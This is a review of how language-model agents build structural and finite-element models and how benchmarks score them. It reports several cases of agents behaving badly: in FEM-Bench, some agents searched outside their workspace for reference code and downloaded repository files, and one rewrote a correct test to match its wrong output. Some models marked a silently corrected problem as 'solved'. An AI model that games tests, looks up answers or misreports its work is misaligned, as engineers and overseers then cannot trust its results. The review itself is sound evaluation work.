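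The redesign also made the system faster, although the change of language model may explain part of this. Run times fell from 269–949 seconds to 75–194 seconds. The old version hit a 30-minute limit on a frame with seven bays and seven storeys. The new version was right in 90% of runs on one seven-bay frame, 100% on another, and 80% on a frame with ten bays and up to ten storeys. One of the researchers needed more than 17 minutes to code the small 3-2-3 frame by hand. None of these times includes checking the result.

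In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (April 2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues used the intermediate JSON file to write code for three solvers at once. The reasoning agents are the same for all three, but each solver has its own translation agents. ETABS needs an extra translation agent because it organises a building by storeys, while the JSON file lists individual nodes and elements.

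An engineer could now compare the results from three solvers, as the paper recommends. This would expose many translation errors but not an error in the JSON file, because all three models come from that file.

Geng and colleagues extend the method to three-dimensional frames in the June 2026 version of their paper. The user describes the floor plan as a grid and gives the number of storeys in each cell, with 0 for an open space such as an atrium. One agent turns this grid into a separate plan for each floor. Other agents then add nodes, girders and slabs floor by floor, and a column agent connects the floors. A run counted as correct only if every monitored result was within 1% of the value from a SAP2000 model that the researchers had built by hand. For each of the ten frames, at least 80% of runs were correct.

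The researchers tested the division of work on three of these frames. Without the agent that separates the floors, accuracy fell from 80–90% to 20–50%. Accuracy was 50–70% when a single agent handled nodes, girders and slabs, and 0% when one translation agent replaced two.

Most of the remaining errors involve sections or loads. Some scripts gave columns the section properties of beams or left out a section, and others omitted loads or added unrequested ones. These errors arise after the last geometry checkpoint, and many of the faulty models would still run, so a user who relied on the checkpoints alone might accept them.

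The translation may not need a language model. Once the JSON file lists every node, section and load, an ordinary program could write the SAP2000 input without leaving any of them out. In the March 2026 version, Python code had already taken over the node lookup and the merging of files. Moving the translation to Python too seems the natural next step, although none of the four papers tests it.

All these scores have two weaknesses. The 20 plane frames differ mainly in their outlines, and none has diagonal bracing or a cantilever, neither of which the plane-frame systems can model. Ten runs per frame is also few, since a system that fails one time in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time.

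The comparisons with general-purpose models need even more care, because those models received only the problem description and an instruction to write the file, while the multi-agent system had syntax templates and modelling rules in its prompts. In April 2026, GPT-5.2 got 18% of the OpenSees runs right and Gemini 3 Pro got 79%, and both scored 0% in SAP2000 and ETABS. In June, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0% on the three-dimensional frames. SAP2000 rejects a file if a table heading is slightly wrong, and GPT-5.2 often wrote "LOAD PATTERNS" instead of "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". A template would prevent that error even if a single agent did all the work.

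In the tests behind the 79% figure, every OpenSees script from Gemini 3 Pro that ran was also correct, whereas most of the running scripts from Gemini 2.5 Pro had the wrong geometry. Spatial reasoning, which first motivated the use of several agents, may therefore no longer be the main obstacle for a strong model on plane frames. It is still an obstacle on three-dimensional frames, where GPT-5.4 filled in or misplaced parts of an atrium and Gemini 3.1 Pro left out many girders. A fair test would give a current model the same templates and solver error messages, and then measure how much the extra agents add.

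### Predefined tools or free code?

Instead of dividing the code-writing among several agents, developers can write the tools in advance, as in Yarmohamadi's assistant. The agent then only chooses a tool, such as a program that builds a frame from a list of spans and heights, and fills in its input values.

Many developers now connect such tools through the Model Context Protocol. *Seismology modeling agent* (2025) describes it as an open standard for linking AI applications to external tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) explains that developers can design a tool once, and any agent that supports the protocol can call it. The trade magazine Cadalyst reports that makers of building-design software are adopting the protocol rapidly, and discusses integrations from Autodesk, Bentley, Bluebeam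 and Trimble.

*Human–AI Teaming in Structural Analysis* (*Buildings*, 2025) uses this approach, and its abstract reports deviations under 1.5% with the protocol and over 400% without it. GPT-4o extracts the values for a reinforced concrete frame into a JSON record, and fixed Python programs build and analyse the frame in OpenSees. If values are missing, the system stops and asks for them instead of guessing.

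In the "without" case, GPT-4o answered directly and used no solver, which the companion data paper, *Toward Responsible AI in High-Stakes Domains* (2025), calls "direct LLM prompting". These figures therefore do not compare predefined tools with free code, and the 400% does not measure how well GPT-4o would have done by writing its own OpenSees script.

The 1.5% figure also needs correcting. The article's own results show differences of up to 2.8% in storey drift (the sideways movement of one floor relative to the next) and in maximum displacement, compared with ETABS models that the researchers built by hand. The total sideways force at the base agreed within 0.03%. The agent's results were virtually identical to those of a hand-written OpenSees model, so the remaining differences come from OpenSees and ETABS, not from the agent. This is a good result, but the test covered only four frames,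 with one prompt each.

The protection comes from how much each tool fixes in advance, not from the protocol itself. A developer could use the protocol to offer a tool that runs any Python code, which would leave the agent as free as before. For the 10 m beam with an overhang, a tool called "add support" would still let an agent wrongly add a roller at the free end. A tool called "overhang beam", which takes only a length, a roller position and a load, would not let it add one. But that tool could not analyse a beam with three supports, and a wrong roller position would still give a wrong answer.

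High-level tools seem the better choice for offices that analyse many similar frames, because developers can test each tool thoroughly before any agent uses it. Free-form code makes more sense for unusual structures, where the reviewer has to expect more errors. A comparison using the same language model and frames would help to show how large the difference is.

### Pipelines that also make the geometry and mesh

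In a frame model, a column can be a single element, but a solid part such as a bracket or a wing needs a mesh that divides it into thousands of small elements. The quality of the mesh affects the calculated stresses. Some systems also automate the meshing and the drawing of the part.

*FeaGPT* (Qi, Xu and Chu, 2025) turns a written request into a shape in the drawing program FreeCAD, a mesh, an analysis in the open-source solver CalculiX and a summary of the results. Its main demonstration covers 432 variants of a small aircraft wing. The system recognised a standard wing profile and filled in a stored template instead of inventing the geometry, which is a sensible way to keep the variants comparable. The evidence for new shapes is a flat plate with a hole, whose volume matched the correct value.

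The paper calls its results "validated", but its checks don't test whether the wing model represents a real wing. All 432 analyses converged, and all the meshes passed checks for gaps and inverted elements. The stresses and displacements for two turbocharger parts fell within "expected ranges", but the paper gives no reference calculation or measurement to compare them with.

For example, the request was for "realistic aerodynamic loads", and the system applied the loads at the wing tip. If the same total lift were spread evenly along the span, the bending moment at the root would be half as large, but a solver would converge equally well in both cases.

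*VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an engineering drawing. Its agents first turn the drawing into a record that does not depend on any particular solver, then write a script for the commercial program Abaqus. Between these steps, an audit checks the record's format, whether the structure could move freely, whether the material values are plausible, and whether the record includes every dimension on the drawing.

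The reported execution success rate is 100%, which means that the Abaqus job finished and left a readable output file. The scores for reading the drawing are much lower, at 0.60 out of 1 for detecting supports and 0.65 for identifying connections between nodes. The connection score penalises both missed and invented connections. Abaqus can still run without an error when a support has been misread. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the final stresses matched a reference, so the 100% rate is not evidence that the stresses were correct.

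In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke's (2026) agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, started from a photograph of a steel L-shaped bracket. In 22 minutes and for about $1, they built a mesh with 171,504 nodes, ran seven analyses and wrote a report in which they concluded that the bracket was too weak and proposed a redesign. Separate reviewing agents could reject a stage and send it back. Wilke later measured the bracket and published the differences between its real dimensions and the agents' estimates, but did not correct the report.

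The measurements test the geometry but not the calculated stresses. Wilke's system handles one major unknown more openly than the others do. The photograph did not show clearly how the bracket was supported, so the agents analysed three possible support arrangements. Wilke requires a professional engineer to review and sign off the analysis, and that engineer would have to find out which arrangement, if any, matches the real bracket.

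## How often is the generated code correct?

Most scores so far come from researchers who tested their own agents on their own beams or frames, so the scores are hard to compare. In a benchmark, many language models answer the same problems and are marked the same way. On a demanding November 2026 benchmark of finite element code, the best model was right in 87.1% of single attempts and the weakest in 32.9%. Letting a model run and revise its code usually raised its score, but no model was right every time.

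### The tasks in FEM-Bench

This benchmark is the second edition of FEM-Bench, which began in 2025 with 33 introductory tasks. Erfan Hamdi, Joel Shor and Emma Lejeune present it in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. The new edition's 17 tasks cover more advanced mechanics, such as metals that stay deformed after yielding, thin plates in bending, rubber-like materials, interfaces that gradually pull apart, and structures that vibrate. Two tasks, though, ask only for a triangular mesh of a circle.

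In each task, the language model has to complete a Python function from a prompt that describes the calculation in detail. For a vibrating solid, for example, the prompt gives the order of the nodes, how to divide the mass among them and the time-stepping method. Some problems come in two or three versions, which differ in how many ready-made helper functions the prompt includes.

The agents in the earlier sections mostly write input for a solver that already contains the elements and equations. In FEM-Bench, the language model writes parts of the solver itself. Its scores therefore measure whether a model can implement a stated calculation, which is a different skill from describing a building correctly in OpenSees.

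Hamdi and colleagues run each generated function on inputs that the model has not seen and compare its outputs with those of their own reference code. An answer passes only if every output matches within a set tolerance. They gave 15 language models five attempts at each task, or 85 runs per model.

### Results from a single attempt

In the "single-pass" test, each language model wrote its code once and could not run it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 87.1%, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied for second at 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lowest. First and second place differ by only four runs out of 85, so the order at the top means little.

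Success rates varied far more between tasks than between the leading models. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one of the circle-meshing tasks in all five attempts. The hardest task required the shape functions of the Specht element, a triangle for modelling thin plates. These functions describe how the plate deflects between the element's nodes. Only 4 of 75 attempts at this task succeeded, two by Fable 5.1 and two by Gemini 4 Argon.

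On a plate-bending problem that uses the same element, the models succeeded in 73 of 75 attempts when the prompt included all five helper functions, in 53 when it included only the Specht shape functions, and in 6 when it included no helpers. So most of the models could put together a plate analysis but could not recall or derive the obscure shape-function formulas it needs.

Mohammadzadeh, Hamdi and colleagues found the same pattern in the first edition, in a task to compute the buckling load of a frame. When the prompt supplied every helper function, the three leading models were right in all five attempts. Without helpers, none of the ten models in the study was right in any attempt.

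These results are fairly reassuring about agents that use an established solver, because OpenSees already contains tested elements and the agent only has to choose and connect them. The results are also a reason for caution when an agent writes an unusual element or material model from scratch.

### Letting the model run and revise its code

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the language models work as agents. SimpleAgent, a minimal program written for the study, lets the model run Python code and submit an answer. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, adds file editing, a command line and a web browser. The table gives the share of correct runs.

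| Language model | Single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Six models and 17 tasks make 102 combinations. SimpleAgent increased the number of correct runs in 41 of them, including 10 where the model had never succeeded before. It reduced the number in 12, including one where it fell to zero. OpenHands increased the number in 31 combinations and reduced it in 18, including five where it fell to zero.

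Some of these changes will be due to chance. A model that is right 80% of the time on a task will get all five attempts right about a third of the time, so a drop from five correct runs to four does not show a real change in accuracy. Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest drops. On one task about separating interfaces, Kimi K3 was right in all five runs without tools. With OpenHands, it used up its budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in all five runs and submitted nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna went from five correct runs to none on a vibration task, although it submitted an answer every time.

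OpenHands hit a token or time limit in 83 of 510 runs, compared with 9 of 510 for SimpleAgent. Wrong code is more dangerous to an engineer than a run that ends with no answer, and the two agents submitted wrong code in 249 of the 1,020 runs.

### One success in three, or three out of three

Claude Opus 5 cost about 45 cents per run with SimpleAgent, so an engineer could easily run it three times on the same problem. Whether that helps depends on what the engineer can do with three answers. Two measures describe the possibilities. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass^3 is the chance that all three are. If c of n attempts at a task were correct, the estimates are:

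Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three attempts from n, and is zero when n is less than three. The benchmark score is the average over all 17 tasks.

Suppose three of five attempts were correct. There are ten ways to choose three attempts from the five. Every choice includes at least one success because only two attempts failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten choices has only successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

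| Correct attempts out of five | Plain success rate | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The estimates for a single task are rough. If the true success rate were exactly 60%, three new attempts would include at least one success 93.6% of the time and would all succeed 21.6% of the time. The formulas are correct on average, so they are more accurate over many tasks.

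With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass^3. It solved 13 tasks in all five attempts. It solved the other four once, twice, twice and three times. The two scores follow from the table:

Pass@3 = (13 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 17 = 96.5%

Pass^3 = (13 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) / 17 = 77.1%

The 96.5% figure is relevant to users who can generate three versions and have an independent way to check which one is right. Without such a check, they may pick a wrong version even when a correct one is among the three. The 77.1% figure is relevant to users who want the agent to be right every time. For users who run it once and use the answer, the relevant figure is the plain success rate, which was 85.9%.

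In these trials, Opus 5 was completely reliable on 13 tasks and unreliable on four, so none of these averages describes a typical task. A user can't know which group a new problem resembles.

Extra tools can also improve Pass@3 without improving Pass^3. SimpleAgent raised GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6%, but Luna's Pass^3 stayed at about 38%. The best Pass^3 among the six models was 78.8%, for Opus 5 with OpenHands. Fable 5.1 reached 79.4% without running any code, so a better language model can help as much as better tools. An experiment with separate coder and tester agents reached 88.8%.

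### Two hundred models

Even a much higher success rate may not be enough for an office that uses an agent every day. Suppose that an agent writes 200 models in a year, that each is right with a probability of 99%, and that the errors are independent. The beam agent and the best plane-frame system scored about 99% on their own simple tests. The probability that all 200 models are right is then

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

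On average, two of the 200 models will be wrong, and the office won't know which ones. For a 95% chance that all 200 are right, each model would need about a 99.97% chance of being right, or roughly one error in 3,900 models.

As with the steps in building a frame, real errors are probably not independent. An agent that misreads one kind of support is likely to misread it in every similar model. The average is still two wrong models a year, but they will tend to come in clusters, which makes both an error-free year and a year with many wrong models more likely.

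Establishing a 99% success rate also takes a lot of testing. An agent that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an error, so an office would need roughly 300 error-free runs to be fairly confident that its agent is at least that good.

### Why "the code ran" is a weak score

Many benchmarks for simulation agents check results less strictly than FEM-Bench. Shi and Zhang (2026) examined a range of these computer-aided engineering (CAE) benchmarks in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* Only two, FoamBench and FEABench, compared results with reference numbers. The others accepted a run that finished or used a language model to judge it. On FoamBench, a set of 110 fluid-flow cases, scores from a language-model judge and a strict numerical check differed by about 20 percentage points.

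The overhang beam from the first section shows how such a gap can arise. If the agent adds a roller at the free end, OpenSees will solve the three-support beam without an error message. The reactions still add up to 10 kN, but the hogging moment over the middle roller falls from 40 kNm to 2.4 kNm. This result would pass a benchmark that only tested whether the run finished, and a designer who used it would leave out most of the top reinforcement.

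*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to solve 15 physics and engineering problems with the commercial program COMSOL. In the best agent's code, 88% of the lines executed, but the agent produced valid answers to only two of the problems. One of those answers passed because it was within 10% of the correct value. The agent reported 20 °C, which is COMSOL's default temperature, and the correct answer was 18.3 °C. A percentage is a poor tolerance for temperatures, since the same answer in kelvin would be off by only 0.6%.

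These results are now out of date. When Shi and Zhang repeated the 15 problems in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved five. Shi and Zhang also say the original system solved five, but Mudur and colleagues report only that it came close to solving one.

Scores are more informative when a benchmark reports each stage separately. In *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), language models write programs to solve partial differential equations, such as those that describe heat flow, fluid flow and elasticity. The benchmark has 645 problems and covers three finite element libraries. A program must first run. Its error must then be no more than about ten times that of a baseline program, and its running time no more than three times the baseline's.

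In the best single-attempt result, 54.1% of the programs Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with the library DOLFINx passed. With a second library, Firedrake, 32.4% of the same model's programs passed, while 40.2% ran but were too inaccurate. With the third, deal.II, 32.3% passed and another 35.1% were accurate but too slow. About two-thirds of the deal.II programs were therefore accurate enough, and that figure might matter more than the official score to an engineer who has time to wait.

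Error messages help with some of these failures. GPT-5.4's score on DOLFINx rose from 46.0% to 59.8% over three attempts with feedback. The feedback mostly helped it fix crashes and misused commands. It helped less when the numerical method was unsuitable, since such programs may run without any message.

CodePDE, an earlier project on the same kind of equation, measures numerical error, running time and convergence (whether the error shrinks as the grid gets finer). *PDEAgent-Bench* included CodePDE's method for generating and debugging solvers among the systems it tested. Using GPT-5.4, the method scored 44.7% on DOLFINx, slightly below GPT-5.4 on its own. The comparison is a little unfair to CodePDE because the test did not allow repairs based on running the code.

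### Benchmarks for structural engineering

The benchmark in *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an engineer's daily work. It contains 150 requests, in English and Chinese, about beams, trusses, frames and similar structures. Fifty are complete requests, fifty require the agent to deal with problems such as missing information or a failed step, and fifty start from an image or a CAD drawing. For a complete request, the structural model the agent builds must match a reference model member by member, and the solver's results must match too.

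Qin and colleagues tested nine language models on the complete requests. With only general instructions, 87.0% of the runs produced a structural model, but 25.0% produced one that matched the reference, and 22.0% passed every check. Counting every finished model as correct would have overstated the success rate about fourfold.

When the agent could also use specialised instructions for each type of structure, 82.9% of the runs passed. The same researchers wrote the instructions and the benchmark, so the instructions may suit these cases unusually well. Strict matching could reject a workable model, such as one that splits a beam into two elements. But all nine language models improved with the instructions, which suggests that good guidance matters a great deal.

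The best model, GLM-5.2, passed 97.3% of its runs and got all three runs right on 92% of the requests. Across all nine models, all three runs were correct on 67.3% of the requests. Qin and colleagues leave out Pass@3 because it would reward an agent for retrying.

*OpenSeesAgentBench* may allow a direct comparison of agents that use OpenSees. It has 90 questions, 24 coding tasks and 900 workflow cases, but its paper reports results only for the benchmark's own reference system. That system produced the expected result in 89%, 70% and 61% of the cases in three groups. These rates were within one case of targets that the researchers had set, so they confirm that the benchmark is as difficult as planned but can't be used to rank agents.

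### What the tests leave out

Like the tests of the beam and frame agents, most of these benchmarks use complete problem statements. StructureClaw is a partial exception because some of its requests leave out information. The agents asked a question in 95.8% of the runs that called for one, and they passed 82.6% of all runs on these incomplete requests. This is encouraging, although the software helped by checking each model for missing data before the analysis. The researchers also chose what to leave out, whereas a real brief may omit something nobody has thought of.

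Agents do worse when they start from a drawing than from text. Six combinations of agent and vision model passed 53.2% of the runs that started from an image or CAD file, and the best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed 76.7%. The agents usually recognised the type of structure but often got its connections, supports or loads wrong. A good score on text does not guarantee a good score on drawings. Kimi K2.6 passed 88.7% of the text runs with missing information and similar problems, but only 13.3% of the runs with drawings.

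Load combinations get little attention, and none of the scores above measures how often a language model chooses the right ones. A building has to resist its own weight together with snow, people, and wind from each direction, and design codes multiply each load by a factor that depends on the combination. An agent that analyses one combination correctly may still miss the one that governs the design.

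Cases that cover a whole project are even rarer. Shi and Zhang found one released case based on a real structural project, from a system called MASSE, which covers load calculation, analysis and a safety assessment. One case is not enough to estimate a success rate. In a real project, the geometry also changes several times, and the agent would have to update every affected model without breaking the others.

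### When the answers are online

An agent can also score high because the language model has seen the answer, or something close to it. In early OpenHands runs, some agents tried to find the reference code outside their workspace. Hamdi and colleagues then isolated the agents from those files but left their internet access on. Agents used the browser in 30 of the 510 runs, and some downloaded files from the public FEM-Bench repository through the command line.

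The repository contained tasks from the first edition, so it did not directly provide the answers to the new ones, but some of its code may have helped. Internet access did not guarantee success, since five of the six models did worse with OpenHands than with SimpleAgent. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but its score alone is not enough to tell whether it benefited from the tools or from something it found online. SimpleAgent's results are easier to interpret because it had no internet access.

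Tutorials raise a similar problem. Engineers do read manuals, but a tutorial may contain most of the answer to a test case adapted from it. The 110 FoamBench cases are adapted from official tutorials for the fluid-flow program OpenFOAM. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.9% of them without the tutorials and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one first. Shi and Zhang take this as evidence that agents need domain knowledge more than elaborate teamwork, and note that a specialised system with six agents had scored only 88.2%. However, that system used older language models. On a set of mechanical simulations, the same requirement to read a tutorial raised the score by only 6.7 points, from 48.9% to 55.6%.

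Turning off an agent's internet access does not help if the test tasks were already in the training data. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues published all the tasks in the first FEM-Bench, and they expect to keep some future tasks private for this reason. An engineering office can build a private test from its own past projects, as long as those projects' models and results have never been online. The office should run each problem several times and compare the answers with results its engineers have already checked.

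## What mistakes do generated models contain, and why do they pass the agent's own tests?

An agent can make a mistake when it reads the problem statement, idealises the structure, writes the code, runs the solver or reports the result. Some mistakes stop the program, so the user at least learns that something is wrong. The more dangerous ones are silent errors, which leave the code running and the output plausible. Researchers have documented both kinds:

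| Where the mistake enters | Documented case | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the statement | A load from 1 m to 2 m becomes a load from 0 m to 2 m | Normal-looking results |
| Idealising the structure | The free end of a beam gains a roller | Normal-looking results |
| Writing the code | A node has a letter where OpenSees needs a number | An error message |
| Writing the code | One girder has no load | Normal-looking results |
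| Running the solver | A SAP2000 file contains a wrong table name | An import error |
| Reporting the result | The agent notices contradictory data and answers a different problem | "Solved" |

### Misread loads and invented supports

When the beam agent of Liu and colleagues fails, it usually makes one of two mistakes. One is adding a roller at a free end. The other occurs when a beam carries a distributed load from 1 m to 2 m and a point load at 1.5 m. The agent sometimes starts the distributed load at 0 m instead, which raises the total load in the benchmark problem from 20 kN to 30 kN. The reactions still match the load in the script, because OpenSees balances whatever load it receives. To see the mistake, the user has to compare the reactions with the 20 kN in the problem statement.

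Liu and colleagues attribute this error to misreading, but a coding error could produce the same script. The beam has separate elements from 0 m to 1 m, 1 m to 1.5 m and 1.5 m to 2 m, so one extra element number in the load command would extend the load in the same way. An intermediate file helps to distinguish the two causes. If the load in the file runs from 1 m to 2 m, the fault is in the code, and rewriting the code may fix it. If it runs from 0 m to 2 m, the agent misread the problem, and every later step will repeat the mistake.

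*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes checks for other misreadings, such as confusing a beam's span with its total length or getting the direction of a load wrong. The two lengths are easy to confuse for the overhang beam, which is 10 m long but spans only 5 m between its supports.

The invented roller is better described as an idealisation mistake, because the problem statement was clear about the supports. Llama 3.3 made a similar mistake in the tests by Deotale and colleagues when it modelled a thin plate as if its thickness could not change.

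### Errors in the code for frames

Frames give an agent more chances to write faulty code. In the October 2025 tests by Geng and colleagues, 61% of the errors that stopped Llama 3.3's scripts were in element definitions, and 27.5% were in node definitions. The scripts used element types that OpenSees does not have, letters as node numbers, and the same number for two nodes. Element definitions accounted for 89% of the errors that stopped GPT-4o's scripts.

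A script with connectivity errors can still run. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the third bay of one frame directly to the fifth and gave another frame an extra storey by misplacing a beam. In the April 2026 tests by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 placed a beam from the leftmost column of a frame to the rightmost, over a middle bay that had fewer storeys. Overall, 51% of GPT-5.2's OpenSees scripts ran but 18% were correct, so about two-thirds of the scripts that ran were wrong.

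An error that stops one script can pass silently in another. In the March 2026 tests by Geng and colleagues, a duplicated element stopped one script. But OpenSees accepts two elements between the same pair of nodes if their numbers differ, and duplicating a column this way makes it twice as stiff in the model.

A missing load or a wrong section usually produces no error message. In the same March tests, an agent left the 10 kN/m load off element 25, although its input correctly described that element as a girder. The bays were 6 m wide, so the frame was missing 60 kN. Some scripts gave a column a beam's section. With the properties in Geng and colleagues' three-dimensional example problem, that mistake would cut the column's bending stiffness to 46% of the correct value about one axis and 7% about the other. The analysis would still finish, but the model would sway too much.

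Some sign and axis mistakes are easier to see than others. One script in the March tests reset a node's horizontal coordinate to zero, which produced a diagonal member that anyone would notice in a drawing. If a script lists the ends of a girder in the opposite order, a distributed load can point up instead of down, but the drawing of the frame stays the same. The user would have to plot the loads as well to see the mistake.

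Even a benchmark could miss an axis mistake. The example problem for the three-dimensional frames lists I22 as the girders' strong-axis moment of inertia, a measure of how well a section resists bending. But by default, SAP2000 uses I33 when a horizontal beam bends under a vertical load, and here I33 is about 18 times smaller. Unless Geng and colleagues rotated the members, the girders would be modeled as if they were lying on their sides. The agent's results would still match the hand-built reference models, because those use the same properties.

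The error analyses for these frames mention no unit errors. This is mildly reassuring, because the problem statements give stiffness in pascals and loads in kilonewtons, so the agent has to convert one of them. But the statements label every value with its unit, and real requests may not.

### Errors when the solver runs

SAP2000 is strict about its input. It successfully imported only 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts for the three-dimensional frames, and 47% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

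In OpenSees, a failed analysis does not stop the Python script. The command `ops.analyze` returns zero if the analysis succeeds and a negative number if it fails. The script for the overhang beam in the first section ignores this number, which matters little for such a simple beam. But in an analysis that increases the load in steps, a script that ignores it could print results from the last successful step, at a lower load than the user asked for. The agent's script should test the number and stop if it isn't zero.

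A generated model can run successfully and still solve the wrong problem. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens with MOOSE, an open-source finite element program for problems that combine several kinds of physics. They gave language models 220 requests and compared the equations, coefficients and boundary conditions in each generated input with an expert's version. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, between 41% and 60% of the inputs that ran differed from the expert's in at least one way.

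The differences usually affected the answer. In a smaller set of cases, 56 of 63 faulty inputs gave results that differed from the expert's by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 inputs that passed every check. The newer GPT-6 Sol did no better, with faults in 68% of the inputs that ran, but Song and colleagues had turned off its reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. These problems are also more varied than plane frames, where every script from Gemini 3 Pro that ran was correct.

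### A flaw noticed but reported as "solved"

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 language models 30 mechanics problems that had no valid solution. In one, a 7.8 m beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Under the stated loads, the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the problem includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end.

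GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the gauge reading as proof that the beam had stayed in contact with the bed, and calculated its answers on that basis. Claude Fable 5.1 identified the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside and solved the corrected problem, but still marked the original as "solved".

Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected version. Five of the 11 mentioned the correction only in prose outside the structured answer, so an automated workflow that passed on only the structured answer would lose the warning. The engineer should therefore see the agent's full reply.

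The wording of the options also matters. Yang and Wang retested four models after changing the option "cannot solve" to "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three of the four solved fewer of the valid ones.

Questioning the agent about a suspicious result may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defend a wrong result with sophisticated, consistent arguments, so further prompting produces more justification instead of a correction. The paper uses "false summit" to mean a simulation that looks correct to users who don't know enough to see what is wrong with it.

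### How 249 wrong programs got through

Many agents test their own work before they submit it, which is called self-verification. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, six language models working as agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 were wrong. The agents had done some testing in all 249 of those runs. Hamdi and colleagues analysed the records to find out why the tests had not prevented the errors.

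The researchers read more than 20 of the failed runs and defined six categories of faulty testing from them. They refined the definitions after trial judgements by language models. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then judged all 249 runs independently. Each judge received the task, the agent's recorded steps, the submitted code, the correct code and the evaluation results. A judge could put a run in more than one category.

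All three judges chose exactly the same categories for 104 runs. GPT-6 Astra adjudicated the other 145. It reviewed the evidence and the judges' reasons without knowing which model had given each one. It could overrule a majority or add a category that no judge had chosen.

| Fault in the agent's testing | Failed runs | Share of the 249 | Agreement between judges (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 182 | 73.1% | 0.61 |
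| Generic consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% | 0.67 |
| Tests that share the code's error | 71 | 28.5% | 0.73 |
| Tests altered to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | 0.72 |
| Code changed after testing | 15 | 6.0% | 0.88 |
| Tolerances too loose to fail | 11 | 4.4% | 0.55 |

These percentages are shares of the failed runs, and they add up to more than 100% because many runs had several faults. Of all 1,020 runs in the experiment, the 182 with inadequate coverage make up 17.8%. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the three judges agreed before adjudication. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

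The percentages are rough. Language models made all the final classifications, and Hamdi and colleagues warn that some may be wrong. The models were also shown which evaluation cases each program had failed, and that hindsight makes it easier to call a set of tests inadequate. More importantly, the researchers did not classify the successful runs. Those agents may have tested just as narrowly but written correct code, so the analysis can't show how many failures better testing would have prevented. The tasks also involved writing parts of a solver, and the mix of faults may differ when an agent only writes a solver's input.

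### What evidence to ask for

Even if the percentages are rough, each category suggests something that an engineer should ask to see before trusting an agent's tests.

Inadequate coverage means the agent's tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a unit cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The program passed, then failed on a mesh with distorted elements. Many terms in the geometry calculations are zero or equal for such a cube, so the test can miss mistakes that an irregular shape would expose. An engineer should ask for a list of the tested cases and compare it with the actual job. For a beam with an overhang, at least one test should load the overhang.

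Many wrong programs pass generic consistency checks. On the same vibration task, GLM-5.2 treated a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid-body behaviour as confirmation of its method, but its program also failed on the distorted mesh. An equilibrium check has the same weakness, as the overhang beam with the invented roller showed. The engineer should ask for specific results with their expected values, such as the reaction at a named support. More than half of the failed runs (137) had both generic checks and inadequate coverage, so more tests of the same kind would probably not be enough.

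A test can miss an error in the code if its expected value contains the same error. In a task about a metal that gets stronger as it yields, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both its program and its expected results. The program passed all of Kimi K3's tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. Song and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked language models to repair MOOSE inputs using the models' own written interpretation of the request. Where the interpretation was wrong, some models changed correct code to match it. Engineers should therefore check where each expected value came from, because a test can't reveal a misreading if the agent derived the value from its own reading of the problem statement.

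Sometimes an agent changes a correct test instead of fixing the program. In another task about yielding metal, Kimi K3's test expected the correct stress, but its program produced a different one. Kimi replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the program's output. The final test report alone would show a pass, so the engineer needs the full test history, including failures and every change to an expected value, with a reason for each change. Some changes will be justified, because agents also write incorrect tests.

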